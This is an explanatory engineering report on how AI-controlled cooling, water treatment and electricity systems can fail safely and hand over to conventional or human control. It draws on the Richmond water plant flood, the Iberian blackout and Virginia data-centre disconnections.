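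Building plants with less spare cooling capacity could cause a more lasting problem. Phaidra expected in 2024 that better control would reduce the need for "over-redundancy" in new plants. If a plant has just enough chillers for an AI to manage, the conventional controller may be unable to cool it on a hot day, whatever state the plant starts in. The recoverable set would then be empty when a fallback is most needed. A buyer can guard against this by requiring the builder to show that the plant can cool its full design load under conventional control alone.

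Alternating the two controllers, as Luo and colleagues did in their trial, tests the fallback starting from conditions the AI has created. They excluded the two hours after every handover from their energy comparison so that one controller's effects did not distort the other's results, but those are the hours an operator most needs to examine for safety. The trial also took place between the warm and cool seasons, so it provides little evidence about a handover during a heatwave.

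### Needless switching

A cautious monitor will sometimes take control from an AI that was doing nothing wrong. Bansal and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, where they made the AI miss a parked obstacle. They compared the AI alone with two designs that added a safety layer, over 10 runs each. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the AI alone hit it every time, while both designs with a safety layer always stopped. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the car did not need to brake, and the AI alone finished all 10 runs. The older of the two safety designs, Simplex, finished only one, because its safety layer could not determine which lane the obstacle was in and kept making emergency stops.

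Synergistic Simplex finished seven. Its safety layer used the AI's own estimate of the lane markings, and only eased off the accelerator for obstacles in the next lane. Safety engineers normally forbid a monitor to rely on the AI it is checking, but Bansal and colleagues prove that it can if the information it takes from the AI is independent of the function being checked. Here, that means a lane fault cannot cause a missed obstacle, or the reverse. The monitor also must not use anything that feeds into the function being checked.

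The drawback is that Synergistic Simplex has a higher accident risk than the older design if both functions fail together. Suppose a lane fault alone has a 50% chance of causing an accident, a missed obstacle has an 80% chance without a safety layer, and a lane fault has a 25% chance of misleading the monitor. With both faults present, the formulas from Bansal and colleagues give an accident probability of 50% for the older design, 60% for Synergistic Simplex and 90% for the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues say neither design's guarantee covers double faults. But in their test, a single neural network produced both outputs from the same sensors, so one bad image could plausibly corrupt both.

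The rule would exclude much of the information that could help a cooling monitor, such as a forecast of server load, because the AI also uses that forecast to choose its settings. The design's other improvement is easier to apply to cooling. Before overriding the AI, the safety layer specifies which limit the proposed action would break and lets the AI try again. In a separate simulation, this allowed 29 of 39 runs to finish without an emergency stop. A cooling AI that sends commands every five minutes and needs less than a minute to calculate them has time for a second attempt, as long as the hall is still below its switching threshold.

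Badly chosen limits can also cause needless switches. Luo and colleagues found that the AI and the conventional controller both sometimes broke some of the limits on measured values, because the limits were too tight. A monitor that enforced them would have handed control from the AI to the conventional controller without improving anything. Running the monitor for a few weeks without letting it switch would reveal such limits before they caused needless switches.

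A needless switch away from the AI stops a car in traffic, but a data centre stays cool and only uses perhaps 10 or 20% more cooling energy until the AI returns. The operator can therefore set a cautious threshold for switching and wait until the hall is well below it, say at 25 °C, before giving control back to the AI. After several switches in one day, a person should find out why before the AI takes over again.

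## Water treatment: the Richmond failure and AI-run plants

A water treatment plant can stop for a few hours without hurting anyone, because the city can draw on clean water stored in tanks. But water may keep flowing through the plant after its pumps stop. In Richmond, Virginia, in January 2025, this turned an 80-minute power cut into days without tap water. No AI was involved. Operators ran most of the plant by hand and used conventional automation for a few tasks and for emergencies.

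Richmond's plant takes water from the James River and supplies more than 250,000 people in the city and neighbouring counties. The Virginia Department of Health's *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025), by engineers the state hired, describes how it works. Pumps lift the river water into channels, where the plant adds alum, a coagulant that makes fine particles clump. Most of the clumps settle in large basins. The water then flows by gravity through 22 filters of sand and crushed coal into underground chambers called clearwells. More pumps lift it into basins where chlorine and ammonia disinfect it, and a final set sends it to the city's pipes and tanks.

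A plant can endanger its customers by sending out too little water, or water with too little disinfectant or too much of another chemical. Pressure normally pushes water out through any crack in a pipe, but when the pressure drops, contaminated water from the surrounding soil can get in. Virginia therefore requires at least 20 pounds per square inch at every customer's connection. Stopping a plant keeps badly treated water from reaching customers, but the pressure drops once the tanks run low.

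Richmond had both kinds of trouble again within five months. Fluoride exceeded its limit in April, and in May clogged filters lowered the pressure so much that the city told people to boil their water, according to WTVR (2025). The state's drinking-water director blamed the May incident on poor operation as well as late maintenance. Poor treatment early in the process can lead to low pressure because the filters have to catch whatever the settling basins miss.

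### Eighty minutes without power

At 5:45 am on 6 January, a winter storm knocked out one of the two power lines feeding the plant. The plant was in "Winter Mode", in which one line powered all the filters and their pumps while the other was kept in reserve. Managers had used this mode for more than 20 years to save money on electricity. An automatic switch called a bus tie should have connected the reserve line, which still had power, but a coil in the switch had burned out. The plant also had generators, but only an electrician could start and connect them, and no electrician worked the night shift.

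The pumps that empty the clearwells stopped, but gravity kept pushing about 42,000 gallons a minute through the filters. The state's engineers estimate that a clearwell overflows in less than three minutes under these conditions. Richmond's clearwells have no overflow pipes, so the water came up through hatches, vents and a loosely bolted valve cover. It flooded the basement rooms housing the pumps, their motors and much of their electrical equipment.

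The plant's designers had foreseen this. Each filter has an electric outlet valve that takes more than a minute to close, and backup batteries should have powered all the valves for that long. But the control system recorded bad data less than a minute after the power failed. The state's engineers concluded that the batteries were past their useful life and had failed almost immediately.

HNTB, an engineering firm hired by the city, did not determine whether the batteries or a wider fault in the control system was to blame, according to The Richmonder's *State will put Richmond water plant on corrective plan*. The state's explanation has better support because it fits the timing of the bad data. Repair records also describe backup power failures in 2021 and 2022, at least one of which flooded the basement.

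The two investigations also differ on the flood's depth. HNTB's final report found two to three feet of water in some places in under 12 minutes, according to The Richmonder's *Final water report released; city estimates the crisis will cost $5 million*. The state's report gives six feet within 10 minutes, the same as HNTB's preliminary findings in Axios' *2 power outages, massive early flooding and more takeaways* (2025). Either depth would have submerged the electrical equipment on the basement floor.

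| Time since the power failed | Event |
|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | Batteries fail and the filter valves stay open |
| Under 3 minutes | Clearwells overflow (estimate) |
| 1 hour 20 minutes | An electrician restores power |
| 2 hours 35 minutes | Water in the basement starts to recede |
| 10 hours 41 minutes | The city tells customers to boil their water |
| 26 hours | The plant begins treating 15.4 million gallons a day |
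| 50 hours | Treated water reaches the main reservoir |
| 66 hours | The plant returns to full flow |
| 75 hours | Pressure reaches the required minimum across the city |
| About 123 hours | The city lifts the advice to boil water |

The control system was also down. Its local controllers had lost battery power, and its network did not reconnect to them when the electricity returned. Operators could not monitor the plant through the system for 18 hours. The state's engineers judged that this did not delay restoring service, because drying and repairing the flooded equipment took longer.

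The return of power also gave a false impression that the trouble was over. At 7:00 am, the plant superintendent asked two neighbouring counties, Henrico and Chesterfield, to take less water. An hour later, the head of the utility told Chesterfield that the power loss had been resolved, and Chesterfield resumed normal withdrawals. But the basement was still flooded, and the city's tanks were supplying everyone. The counties first heard after 2:30 pm that the plant might stay down all day.

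### Why nobody closed the valves by hand

The filter outlet valves are at the lowest level of the building, which floods first. Staff have to climb down a ladder from a walkway to reach each one, and the area has no emergency lighting. HNTB considered it impractical to close 22 valves quickly by hand, and dangerous once the flooding had started. The operators also couldn't see that the valves were open, because the display had failed along with the control system.

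Plant staff started two portable pumps, as the emergency checklist required. By the operators' figures, each could remove about 1,770 gallons a minute, so together they could handle only a twelfth of the incoming flow. According to HNTB, the pumps also discharged near the plant's intake, and the water flowed back into the basement. Staff later closed 19 gates on the inlet side of the filters by hand. Closing most of the gates took at least half an hour, and the water already in the filters kept draining into the clearwells.

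More people would probably not have helped. The state's engineers calculated that an electrician on site would have needed at least 50 minutes to restore power, by which time the water would have damaged the valve motors.

The grace time for these valves is less than three minutes. Automatic closure takes a little over one minute, so it passes the grace-time test, but no handover to people would be fast enough. A utility that names its staff as the fallback for an AI therefore has to check each device separately, because operators may have hours to take over chemical dosing but too little time to take over a valve.

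### Valves that close when the power fails

In normal operation, an operator chooses a flow rate for each filter, and the outlet valve adjusts to hold it. City of Richmond's *After-action Tracker* (2025) lists HNTB's recommendation that the control system, when it switches to battery power, put the valves into manual mode and change their set point to zero, so they close without operator action. HNTB wanted Plant 1, the older half of the works, to use the programming already in Plant 2.

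A set point of zero closes a valve only if the controller is running, the command reaches the valve and the valve's motor has power. In January, all three depended on batteries. HNTB therefore also recommended two battery units in each plant, each able to run for an hour and powerful enough to close all the valves at once. Two units bought together will age together, so replacing them in different years would better protect against a common-cause failure.

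The state's engineers recommended valve motors with a mechanical fail-safe that would close the valve even if the batteries and communications both failed, like the spring-loaded shutdown valve that closes when its signal disappears. HNTB also proposed floats in the clearwells that would close the filter valves whenever the water rose too high, whatever the control system commanded. The floats would protect the plant if a pump broke while the power stayed on, which the battery signal does not cover, or if an AI misjudged the balance between water entering and leaving the clearwell.

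A valve that closes by default will sometimes close when nothing is wrong. With no water coming in, the clearwell level soon drops and the pumps lose suction. Restarting each pump takes several minutes and usually a visit to the pump room. The plant might be out of service for an hour or two, but the city's tanks can cover that, and it is much less disruptive than 66 hours of repairs.

Operators cannot rely on any of these devices without testing them. Richmond had no maintenance schedule for its batteries, and staff replaced them only when a built-in monitor sounded an alarm. The state's engineers warned that such monitors are not always reliable and recommended a functional test every six months. The most convincing test is to cut power to the valves at a quiet time, first on one filter and then on all of them together, and see whether the valves close.

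### Stored water as grace time

When a treatment plant stops, the grace time in hours is

24 × usable stored water ÷ daily demand.

A city that stores 30 million gallons of water and uses 60 million gallons a day has a 12-hour supply. A 36-hour repair would leave it without water for 24 hours.

Richmond was in a worse position because its tanks lasted less than 12 hours and full production took 66 hours to resume. Byrd Park Reservoir, which normally holds about three-quarters of the city's stored water, was half empty because contractors were replacing its roof. The table shows how long the reservoir alone could have supplied the system.

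| Usable water at Byrd Park | Daily demand | Grace time | Shortfall against 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.9 million gallons (one basin) | 60 million gallons | 8.4 hours | 57.6 hours |
| 41.8 million gallons (both basins) | 60 million gallons | 16.7 hours | 49.3 hours |
| 20.9 million gallons | 30 million gallons | 16.7 hours | 49.3 hours |
| 41.8 million gallons | 30 million gallons | 33.4 hours | 32.6 hours |

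Halving demand gains as much time as doubling the storage, and a utility can ask for it on the first morning, so the early message to Chesterfield was a serious mistake. The shortfalls are somewhat overstated, because the plant produced some water before it returned to full flow. But even with both basins and half the usual demand, the water would have run out before the repair was finished. Supplying 60 million gallons a day for 66 hours takes 165 million gallons, about three times what the whole reservoir can hold.

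Shortening the repair is therefore more realistic than storing enough water to outlast it. The state's report says utilities typically store at least an average day's supply, or half the supply needed on the highest-demand day. A plant that stops undamaged can often restart well within that time, so the tanks can supply customers until it does. When the backup power failed in 2021, Richmond lost production for four hours, which the tanks could cover. If the valves had closed in January 2025, the plant might have restarted the same day, although neither investigation tested this.

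An operator should recalculate the grace time whenever a tank goes out of service. The reservoir work made Winter Mode riskier than the year before, even though nothing had changed at the plant.

### A default for each device

Some devices in a treatment plant should stop when their controller fails, and others should keep running, so a single default for the whole plant would be wrong. These defaults would suit a plant like Richmond's.

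| Device | Default when its controller fails | Independent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Filter outlet valves | Close | High water in the clearwell closes them |
| Raw-water pumps | Stop if the filters close | High water above the filters stops them |
| Coagulant and most other chemical feeds | Hold a fixed dose in proportion to the flow; stop when the flow stops | A maximum dose stops the feed |
| Chlorine feed | Continue while water is flowing | Low chlorine at the outlet stops water leaving the plant |
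| Distribution pumps | Continue under local pressure control | Low water on the inlet side stops them |

Chemical feed pumps should not just keep running at their last speed. Richmond typically adds 39 milligrams of alum per litre. If the pumps had been set for a plant flow of 60 million gallons a day and stayed at that speed when the plant restarted at 15.4 million, the dose would have risen to about 152 milligrams per litre. Adjusting the feed to the flow prevents this, but only if the flow meter is accurate. Richmond's operators said their raw-water meters disagreed with other measurements by up to 50%, so they compared several readings and calculated the alum dose themselves. A conventional fallback controller connected to the same meters would get the dose wrong, and so might an AI.

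Chlorine is different because stopping the feed while water keeps flowing sends undisinfected water towards the city. The basins where the chlorine works give the operator some time to respond. If the two halves of Richmond's plant share a flow of 60 million gallons a day equally, water takes an average of about 62 minutes to pass through the smaller basin (1.3 million gallons) and about two hours and 36 minutes to pass through the larger one (3.26 million gallons). Some water gets through faster than the average, so the operator has less than an hour to restore the chlorine or close the smaller basin's outlet. The larger basin can continue to supply water in the meantime. The ammonia feed should stop along with the chlorine, because ammonia stays in the water if it has no chlorine to react with.

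If both basins lose their chlorine and the tanks run low, it is probably better for the operator to keep the pressure up with poorly disinfected water, and tell people to boil it, than to let the pipes empty. Richmond's customers had to boil their water anyway after the pressure fell, and many had none for washing or flushing toilets. Continuing to supply the water would be wrong after an overdose of a chemical such as fluoride, which boiling does not remove.

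Distribution pumps should keep running if they lose contact with the central control system, but stop if the water supplying them runs too low. Richmond's Cofer Road pumping station can hold a steady pressure on its own if it loses that contact. At Huguenot Road, hard-wired switches stop the pumps if the tank gets too low. Byrd Park Main had neither a connection to the control system nor adequate safety cut-offs. On 6 January its pumps kept running at constant speed after the plant stopped, and emptied the chlorine basins without the plant's staff noticing.

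Those empty basins made the restart harder. Some valves in Plant 2 need water pressure from the city's pipes to move, and that pressure was gone. Staff started with Plant 2, discovered the problem and switched to Plant 1, which has electric valves. The state's engineers estimated the delay at an hour or two. Equipment needed to restart a service should not depend on that service, and a utility can find such dependencies only by working through a full restart, on paper or in an exercise.

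### Alarms for a plant with nobody in it

Wisconsin allows some treatment plants to run unattended, on conditions that would also suit an AI-run plant. The *Wisconsin Administrative Code* calls for alarms for problems including flooding, power failure, intruders, a failed chemical feeder and a dose outside its intended range. Operators must be able to override every function by hand. The control system needs battery backup, a standby operator must be on call, and someone must visit every day. The plant's manual must also cover "challenge testing", in which staff deliberately create alarm conditions to check that the alarm works.

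Richmond's plant was staffed day and night, but it would have struggled to meet some of these conditions. Alarms on its main electrical switchgear had once reached a control room, but an earlier project cut the connection, and by 2025 they showed only on a panel beside the equipment. The plant's batteries would have satisfied a rule that only required it to have them, but a challenge test would have shown in about a minute that they were inadequate.

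Most alarms still need someone to act on them, and a standby operator may live half an hour away. An alarm for a filter valve fault or a chemical overdose should therefore trigger the safe action directly, then call the operator. If the plant shuts down, a person should confirm the cause before it restarts, or the same fault may recur every few minutes.

### What AI controls in water plants

South Korea's state water company, K-water, has gone furthest in giving AI control of treatment. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes an autonomous plant at Hwaseong, where the company completed a pilot in April 2022. AI also manages energy use, predicts equipment failures and analyses security video. A summary published by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government gives the plant's capacity as 260,000 cubic metres (about 69 million gallons) a day, close to Richmond's usual output. According to the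 summary, AI calculates the chemical doses and people have minimal involvement in dosing, and K-water planned to introduce the system at 43 plants by 2024. The plant's 25 employees work in teams of four.

The AI system described in Shin's (2025) slides on treatment plants chooses chemical doses and schedules the filters according to their water levels, the flow and the price of electricity at different times of day. It also predicts how much ozone will remain in the water and sets the injection rate accordingly. Operators without AI test a sample, compare the result with a reference table and adjust the dose, which takes more than 30 minutes when the water changes suddenly. AI's advantage is greatest after heavy rain, when the river turns muddy. According to Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, the system adjusts to such changes without manual intervention, and an international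 standard based on K-water's technology has reached its final approval stage.

Other Korean operators have followed with narrower or newer systems. Daejeon planned to have AI coagulant dosing in full operation at its Wolpyeong plant from May 2025 (The Asia Business Daily, *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*). In December 2025, a government-funded research institute announced that it had demonstrated autonomous control that keeps water quality steady with fewer chemicals (The Asia Business Daily, *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*). In April 2026, Busan announced an AI project at the Myeongjang plant; the project began with consulting and energy research (Busan Metropolitan City, *Mayor Park Heong-joon*, 2026).

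K-water is also working with OpenAI on language models for the water sector and on frameworks for autonomous plant operation, according to Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025). A plant that depended on a remotely hosted model would also have to keep running when it lost its outside connection.

Operators promote these systems mainly for steadier water quality, lower energy use and fewer human errors. A buyer also needs to know what each device does in the first minute after the AI stops, and who or what sets the doses an hour later. K-water's four-person teams suggest that Hwaseong has people available to take over, but team size does not show how well or for how long they could run the plant without the AI.

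AI would have made little difference in Richmond once the power had failed, because it would have lost its sensors and control of the valves. Using AI to predict equipment failures might have helped months earlier, but only if it had monitored the batteries, which nobody had put on the regular maintenance schedule.

### Running the plant without the AI

The AI's energy-saving work can stop at once, because filters can run on a fixed schedule and pumps can run whatever the price of electricity, though the bill will be higher. The greater risk comes while the AI is still working. If it also managed the city's tanks, it might let them run low while it waited for cheaper power. Winter Mode was a similar decision made by people, which saved money every day but reduced the plant's protection against a rare failure. When demand is 60 million gallons a day, each million gallons missing from Richmond's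 tanks shortens the grace time by 24 minutes. The operator should therefore set a minimum tank level, based on how long repairs take, that the AI cannot change.

Coagulant dosing can fall back to a simple rule that sets the dose from the flow and muddiness of the water. Holding the AI's last dose could be risky. An AI that saves chemicals may have cut the dose to the minimum the current river water requires, and rain in the next hour could make that too low. The fallback should use a higher dose, within a tested range, until an operator has analysed a sample.

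Instruments provide an independent check by measuring how cloudy the water is as it leaves each filter. Richmond's operators take a filter out of service as the reading approaches 0.1 on the standard turbidity scale. An automatic version could close only the affected filter, much as FPRSA-R should have set aside only the bad flight plan. Each filter can treat up to about 6.2 million gallons a day, so 10 of Richmond's 22 are enough for a demand of 60 million. The spare filters can replace a damaged one, but they can't compensate for a wrong dose of coagulant, which affects the water going to all of them. If water from several filters turns cloudy at the same time, the plant should reduce its flow or stop while the tanks supply the city.

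A plant can safely stop treating water if its valves close, nothing floods and it can restart before the tanks run down. It must disinfect any water it continues to send out. The pipes must stay pressurized throughout, so the distribution pumps and their local controls need the strongest protection from anything that might disable the AI.

A utility could test all this by turning the AI off for a full shift, first in calm weather and later after heavy rain. Staff would set the doses themselves, and managers would find out whether four people are enough. The utility should start with full tanks in case they are not. Luo and colleagues got similar practice in their cooling trial by alternating controllers every day.

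## Electricity grids: losing the control room and disconnecting for protection

A city's water tanks can supply it for hours after the treatment plant stops. Most electricity grids store very little energy, so generators have to produce as much power as customers use at every moment. If they produce too little, they slow down, and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 Hz (60 Hz in North America). The grid as a whole therefore has to be fail-operational, but most of its parts are fail-safe. A generator, a power line or a data centre disconnects when conditions could damage it, and if too many disconnect at once, the whole grid can fail. No AI was in control in any of the failures described below.

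### Four layers of control

| Layer | Typical response time | What it does | Needs a central computer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Under 0.1 seconds | Open circuit breakers around a fault | No |
| Generator governors | Seconds | Change each generator's output when the frequency changes | No |
| Automatic generation control | Seconds to minutes | Sends new set points to generators to bring the frequency back to normal | Yes |
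| Dispatch | Minutes to hours | Decides which generators run and how much they produce | Normally, but staff can give instructions by telephone |

A protective relay measures current and voltage at its own site and opens a breaker if it detects a fault, such as a short circuit. When a line failed in Virginia in July 2026, the relays cleared the fault in two to three cycles of the alternating current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds (Wharton, 2026, *Dominion Load Transfer Event*).

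A governor measures the speed of its own generator and lets in more steam or water when the speed drops. Its droop setting determines how strongly it responds. With 5% droop, a generator would go from zero to full output if the frequency fell by 5%, which is 2.5 Hz on a 50 Hz grid.

Suppose a 1,000 MW power station suddenly disconnects, leaving generators with a total capacity of 50,000 MW, all with 5% droop and room to increase their output. Ignoring any change in demand, the frequency settles lower by

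0.05 × 50 × 1,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.05 Hz.

The new frequency is therefore about 49.95 Hz. Each 500 MW generator has added 10 MW, using no information except its own speed. The governors hold this extra output only while the frequency is low, so the frequency stays at 49.95 Hz until automatic generation control restores it. This central program compares the frequency and the flows to neighbouring grids with their targets and sends corrections every few seconds.

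The governors can manage without that program for a while. If the control room fails at the same time as the power station, and demand is rising by 2,000 MW an hour, the frequency falls by a further 0.1 Hz an hour. The grace time is an hour and a half if the operator wants to keep the frequency above 49.8 Hz. If half the generators were already at full output, only 25,000 MW of capacity could respond. The frequency would first settle at 49.9 Hz and then fall twice as fast, leaving only half an hour. An AI that schedules generators to save money could shorten the grace time by keeping less capacity in reserve, much as a cooling AI can use up the margin its fallback needs.

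Voltage needs separate control. It depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without delivering net energy. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers it. Large generators have automatic voltage regulators that do this locally, again without a central computer. Wharton's presentation shows that in the July 2026 event, one generator close to the disturbance changed its reactive output by 266 megavars (the unit of reactive power) to bring the voltage down, and one further away changed its output by 150.

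### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the remote controls of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. At one company, Kyivoblenergo, they disconnected 30 substations for three hours from about 3:35 pm, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). Operators switched to manual mode, and crews closed the breakers by hand at the substations.

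Power was back within hours, but the control systems took much longer to recover. US investigators released their findings in late February 2016, according to Dark Reading's *Lessons From The Ukraine Electric Grid Hack* (2016). All three companies were still running under constraints then, two months after the attack. A fallback that depends on people therefore needs enough staff to cover months of shifts.

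Reconnecting 30 substations in three hours averages 10 an hour. A company that had automated its network and kept only enough crews to reconnect three an hour would have needed 10 hours. Reconnecting by hand also requires breakers that a person can still operate on site, and staff who know which ones to close first.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, requires operators of the high-voltage grid to have a backup for their control rooms. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, approved an early version of this rule in its *Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2011). That version applied to reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities (which keep supply and demand equal), but not to local distribution companies like the three in Ukraine. Under a later version, *EOP-008-2*, the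 backup must be fully working within two hours of losing the main control centre.

In the first example above, the grace time was an hour and a half, so a two-hour transition would be too slow unless staff telephoned power stations in the meantime. The standard also requires a written process for operating during the transition and procedures that specify who has authority to start it.

Operators are also required to have a process for keeping the backup consistent with the main centre. This makes it easier for staff to move between them, but two centres that run the same AI model could fail together, as NATS's two systems did. An operator that uses AI in its main centre should make sure the backup can do the job with conventional software.

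### Iberia, 28 April 2025

Just after 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. The blackout lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. In its final report of March 2026, summarised in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel attributed the collapse to a combination of many factors. The blackout was the first in Europe to result from a cascade of disconnections caused by excessive voltage.

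In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to oscillate across the grid. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but these steps also raised the voltage, because a lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power.

Spanish rules at the time made the problem worse. Most wind and solar plants had to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 megavars while producing 100 MW, for example, would absorb only 10 while producing 50 MW, even if the grid needed it to absorb more. From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rose.

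| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points on the Spanish grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW starts to disconnect across several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
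| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Each plant disconnected as a precaution, but together the disconnections did great harm. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The grid lost its alternating-current lines to France 24 seconds after the first large disconnection.

Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants were therefore allowed to disconnect as soon as the grid exceeded its highest permitted voltage, and the rest had a margin of only 5 kV.

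Some plants disconnected sooner than the rules allowed. According to Digital Substation, at least ten disconnections broke the requirements, and some units disconnected instantly because of a voltage measured away from their grid connection point. More disconnections may have broken the requirements. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not determine why some generators had disconnected, because their owners said they had no fault recordings.

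Disconnection for protection was only one of the causes. Several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. The panel's simulations show that more reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel now recommends switching the reactors automatically. A relay that connects a reactor when the voltage rises above a set level could do this without AI or a network connection.

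The emergency defences worked as designed, but they were designed for a different kind of failure and gave almost no protection against this one. As the frequency fell, automatic load shedding disconnected customers to reduce demand. That is the right response to a shortage of generation, but it can't correct excessive voltage and may raise it further by leaving the lines more lightly loaded. According to POWER Magazine, the simulations also showed that more inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning machines to changes in speed, would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe.

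Grid specialist Nicholas Etherden, quoted by Digital Substation, puts most emphasis on poor voltage control by conventional generators. The panel's evidence implicates both conventional and renewable plants, but the wind and solar plants were largely operating as Spanish rules required, so it would be wrong to blame renewable energy as such. Small rooftop systems made the problem worse by disconnecting when the voltage rose, and grid operators could neither see nor control them.

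### Data centres leaving the grid in Virginia

Voltage also rises when large customers disconnect, because the lines supplying them carry less power. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how nearby data centres moved about 1,500 MW of demand to backup power, although the utility had not disconnected any of them.

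Many faults on power lines are temporary, so after a relay opens a breaker, automatic equipment closes it again in case the fault has cleared. This fault was permanent, so each reclosing caused another short circuit. The line had six faults in 82 seconds, and each fault cut the nearby voltage to 25–40% of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds.

Data centres have batteries that supply the servers during such dips, and many switch back to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also count the dips and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, move to backup power until staff reconnect them. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment, about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected from the grid, and it did not return for hours.

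The line's breakers and the data centres' controls both worked as designed, but nobody had designed them to work together. The first fault and the immediate attempt to reclose the breakers caused two voltage dips, and each later round of attempts caused two more. If the rounds had been more than a minute apart, the controls would never have counted three dips. NERC advises grid operators to consider the effect on such customers when they set the timing of reclosing attempts.

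The same thing happened on a larger scale on 22 July 2026, when another line failed in northern Virginia. According to PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected first. This raised the voltage, and about a minute later another 1,099 MW of demand disconnected in response. The second wave resembled the Iberian cascade, except that customers disconnected instead of generators.

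| | July 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand that left the grid | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency (normal is 60 Hz) | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Recovery | Frequency normal in about 4 minutes | Power imbalance back within limits in 9 minutes |
| Return of the demand | Hours later for most of it | Within 30 minutes |

Other customers kept their power on both occasions. Governors can reduce output when demand disappears, just as they raise it when a power station fails. But according to POWER Magazine, generators already at their minimum can't go any lower. PJM's operators ordered other generators to produce less. Automatic equipment and staff also switched off capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, to bring the voltage down.

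These events were much milder than Iberia's, partly because PJM belongs to a very large interconnected grid. On the 50,000 MW example grid, losing 3,800 MW of demand would raise the frequency by 0.19 Hz, almost four times the drop caused by losing the 1,000 MW power station.

### Ride-through rules and the owners' objections

A ride-through rule specifies how large a disturbance equipment must tolerate, and for how long, before it may disconnect. Grid operators first had problems with wind and solar plants disconnecting too soon, and PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. After the 2026 event, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said data centres were also "disconnecting too early".

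Texas regulators approved ride-through rules for data centres in July 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). The state's grid operator, ERCOT, had proposed the rules, and the industry contested many details. ERCOT explained in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026) that it had started with data centres and cryptocurrency mines because they may drop off the grid during shallow dips that most other large customers ride through.

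The Data Center Coalition, which represents the owners, proposed its own versions of the voltage limits during the negotiations. These proposals are not the final rule, but the changes from one to the next show what the owners wanted.

| Voltage as a share of normal | Minimum time connected, February 2026 version | Minimum time connected, March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Above 120% | None | None |
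| 110–120% | 2 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 90–110% | No time limit | No time limit |
| 80–90% | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 50–80% | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 35–50% | 0.25 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| 20–35% | 0.25 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Below 20% | 0.15 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

The most serious objection is that the high-voltage requirement could destroy servers. The Data Center Coalition's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) says that two seconds at 110–120% is longer than the industry's standard for sensitive electronics allows. The Coalition warned of failed power supplies, corrupted data and possible fires, and asked for half a second.

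But this objection would not have excused the data centres that disconnected in July 2024. The voltage that evening peaked at 107% of normal, which both versions require data centres to tolerate indefinitely. Short time limits could also be self-defeating, because each data centre that disconnects raises the voltage for those still connected.

The low-voltage limits matter more to that event. The February version would have required a data centre to stay connected through all six dips, while the March version would have let it disconnect during any dip below 35% that lasted more than 20 milliseconds, including the deepest ones in Virginia. The Coalition argued that more than 90% of faults leave the voltage above 35%. ERCOT replied that after a deeper dip, a data centre must return to near its previous consumption within two seconds. A grid could handle a two-second absence much more easily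 than one of several hours.

The draft also prohibited data centres from disconnecting based solely on the number of voltage dips they had counted, if the rule required them to ride through each one. The Coalition wanted an exception for counting schemes coordinated with the line's reclosing equipment. The exception would be reasonable if the grid operator tested the coordination, because the problem in 2024 was that nobody had tested it.

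The owners also object to the cost and the timetable. In earlier comments from February 2026, the Data Center Coalition wrote that some of the requirements were several years from being achievable, and that even advanced data centres typically have backup power for only part of their load. It added that battery systems protect equipment and are "not a failsafe for grid operations". The coalition would prefer ERCOT to strengthen the grid itself, and noted that battery storage had helped raise the largest sudden loss of demand the grid can tolerate from 2,600 to 3,400 MW. Developers told E&E News that compliance could cost billions of dollars (*Texas takes aim at threat of ‘cascading’ outages*).

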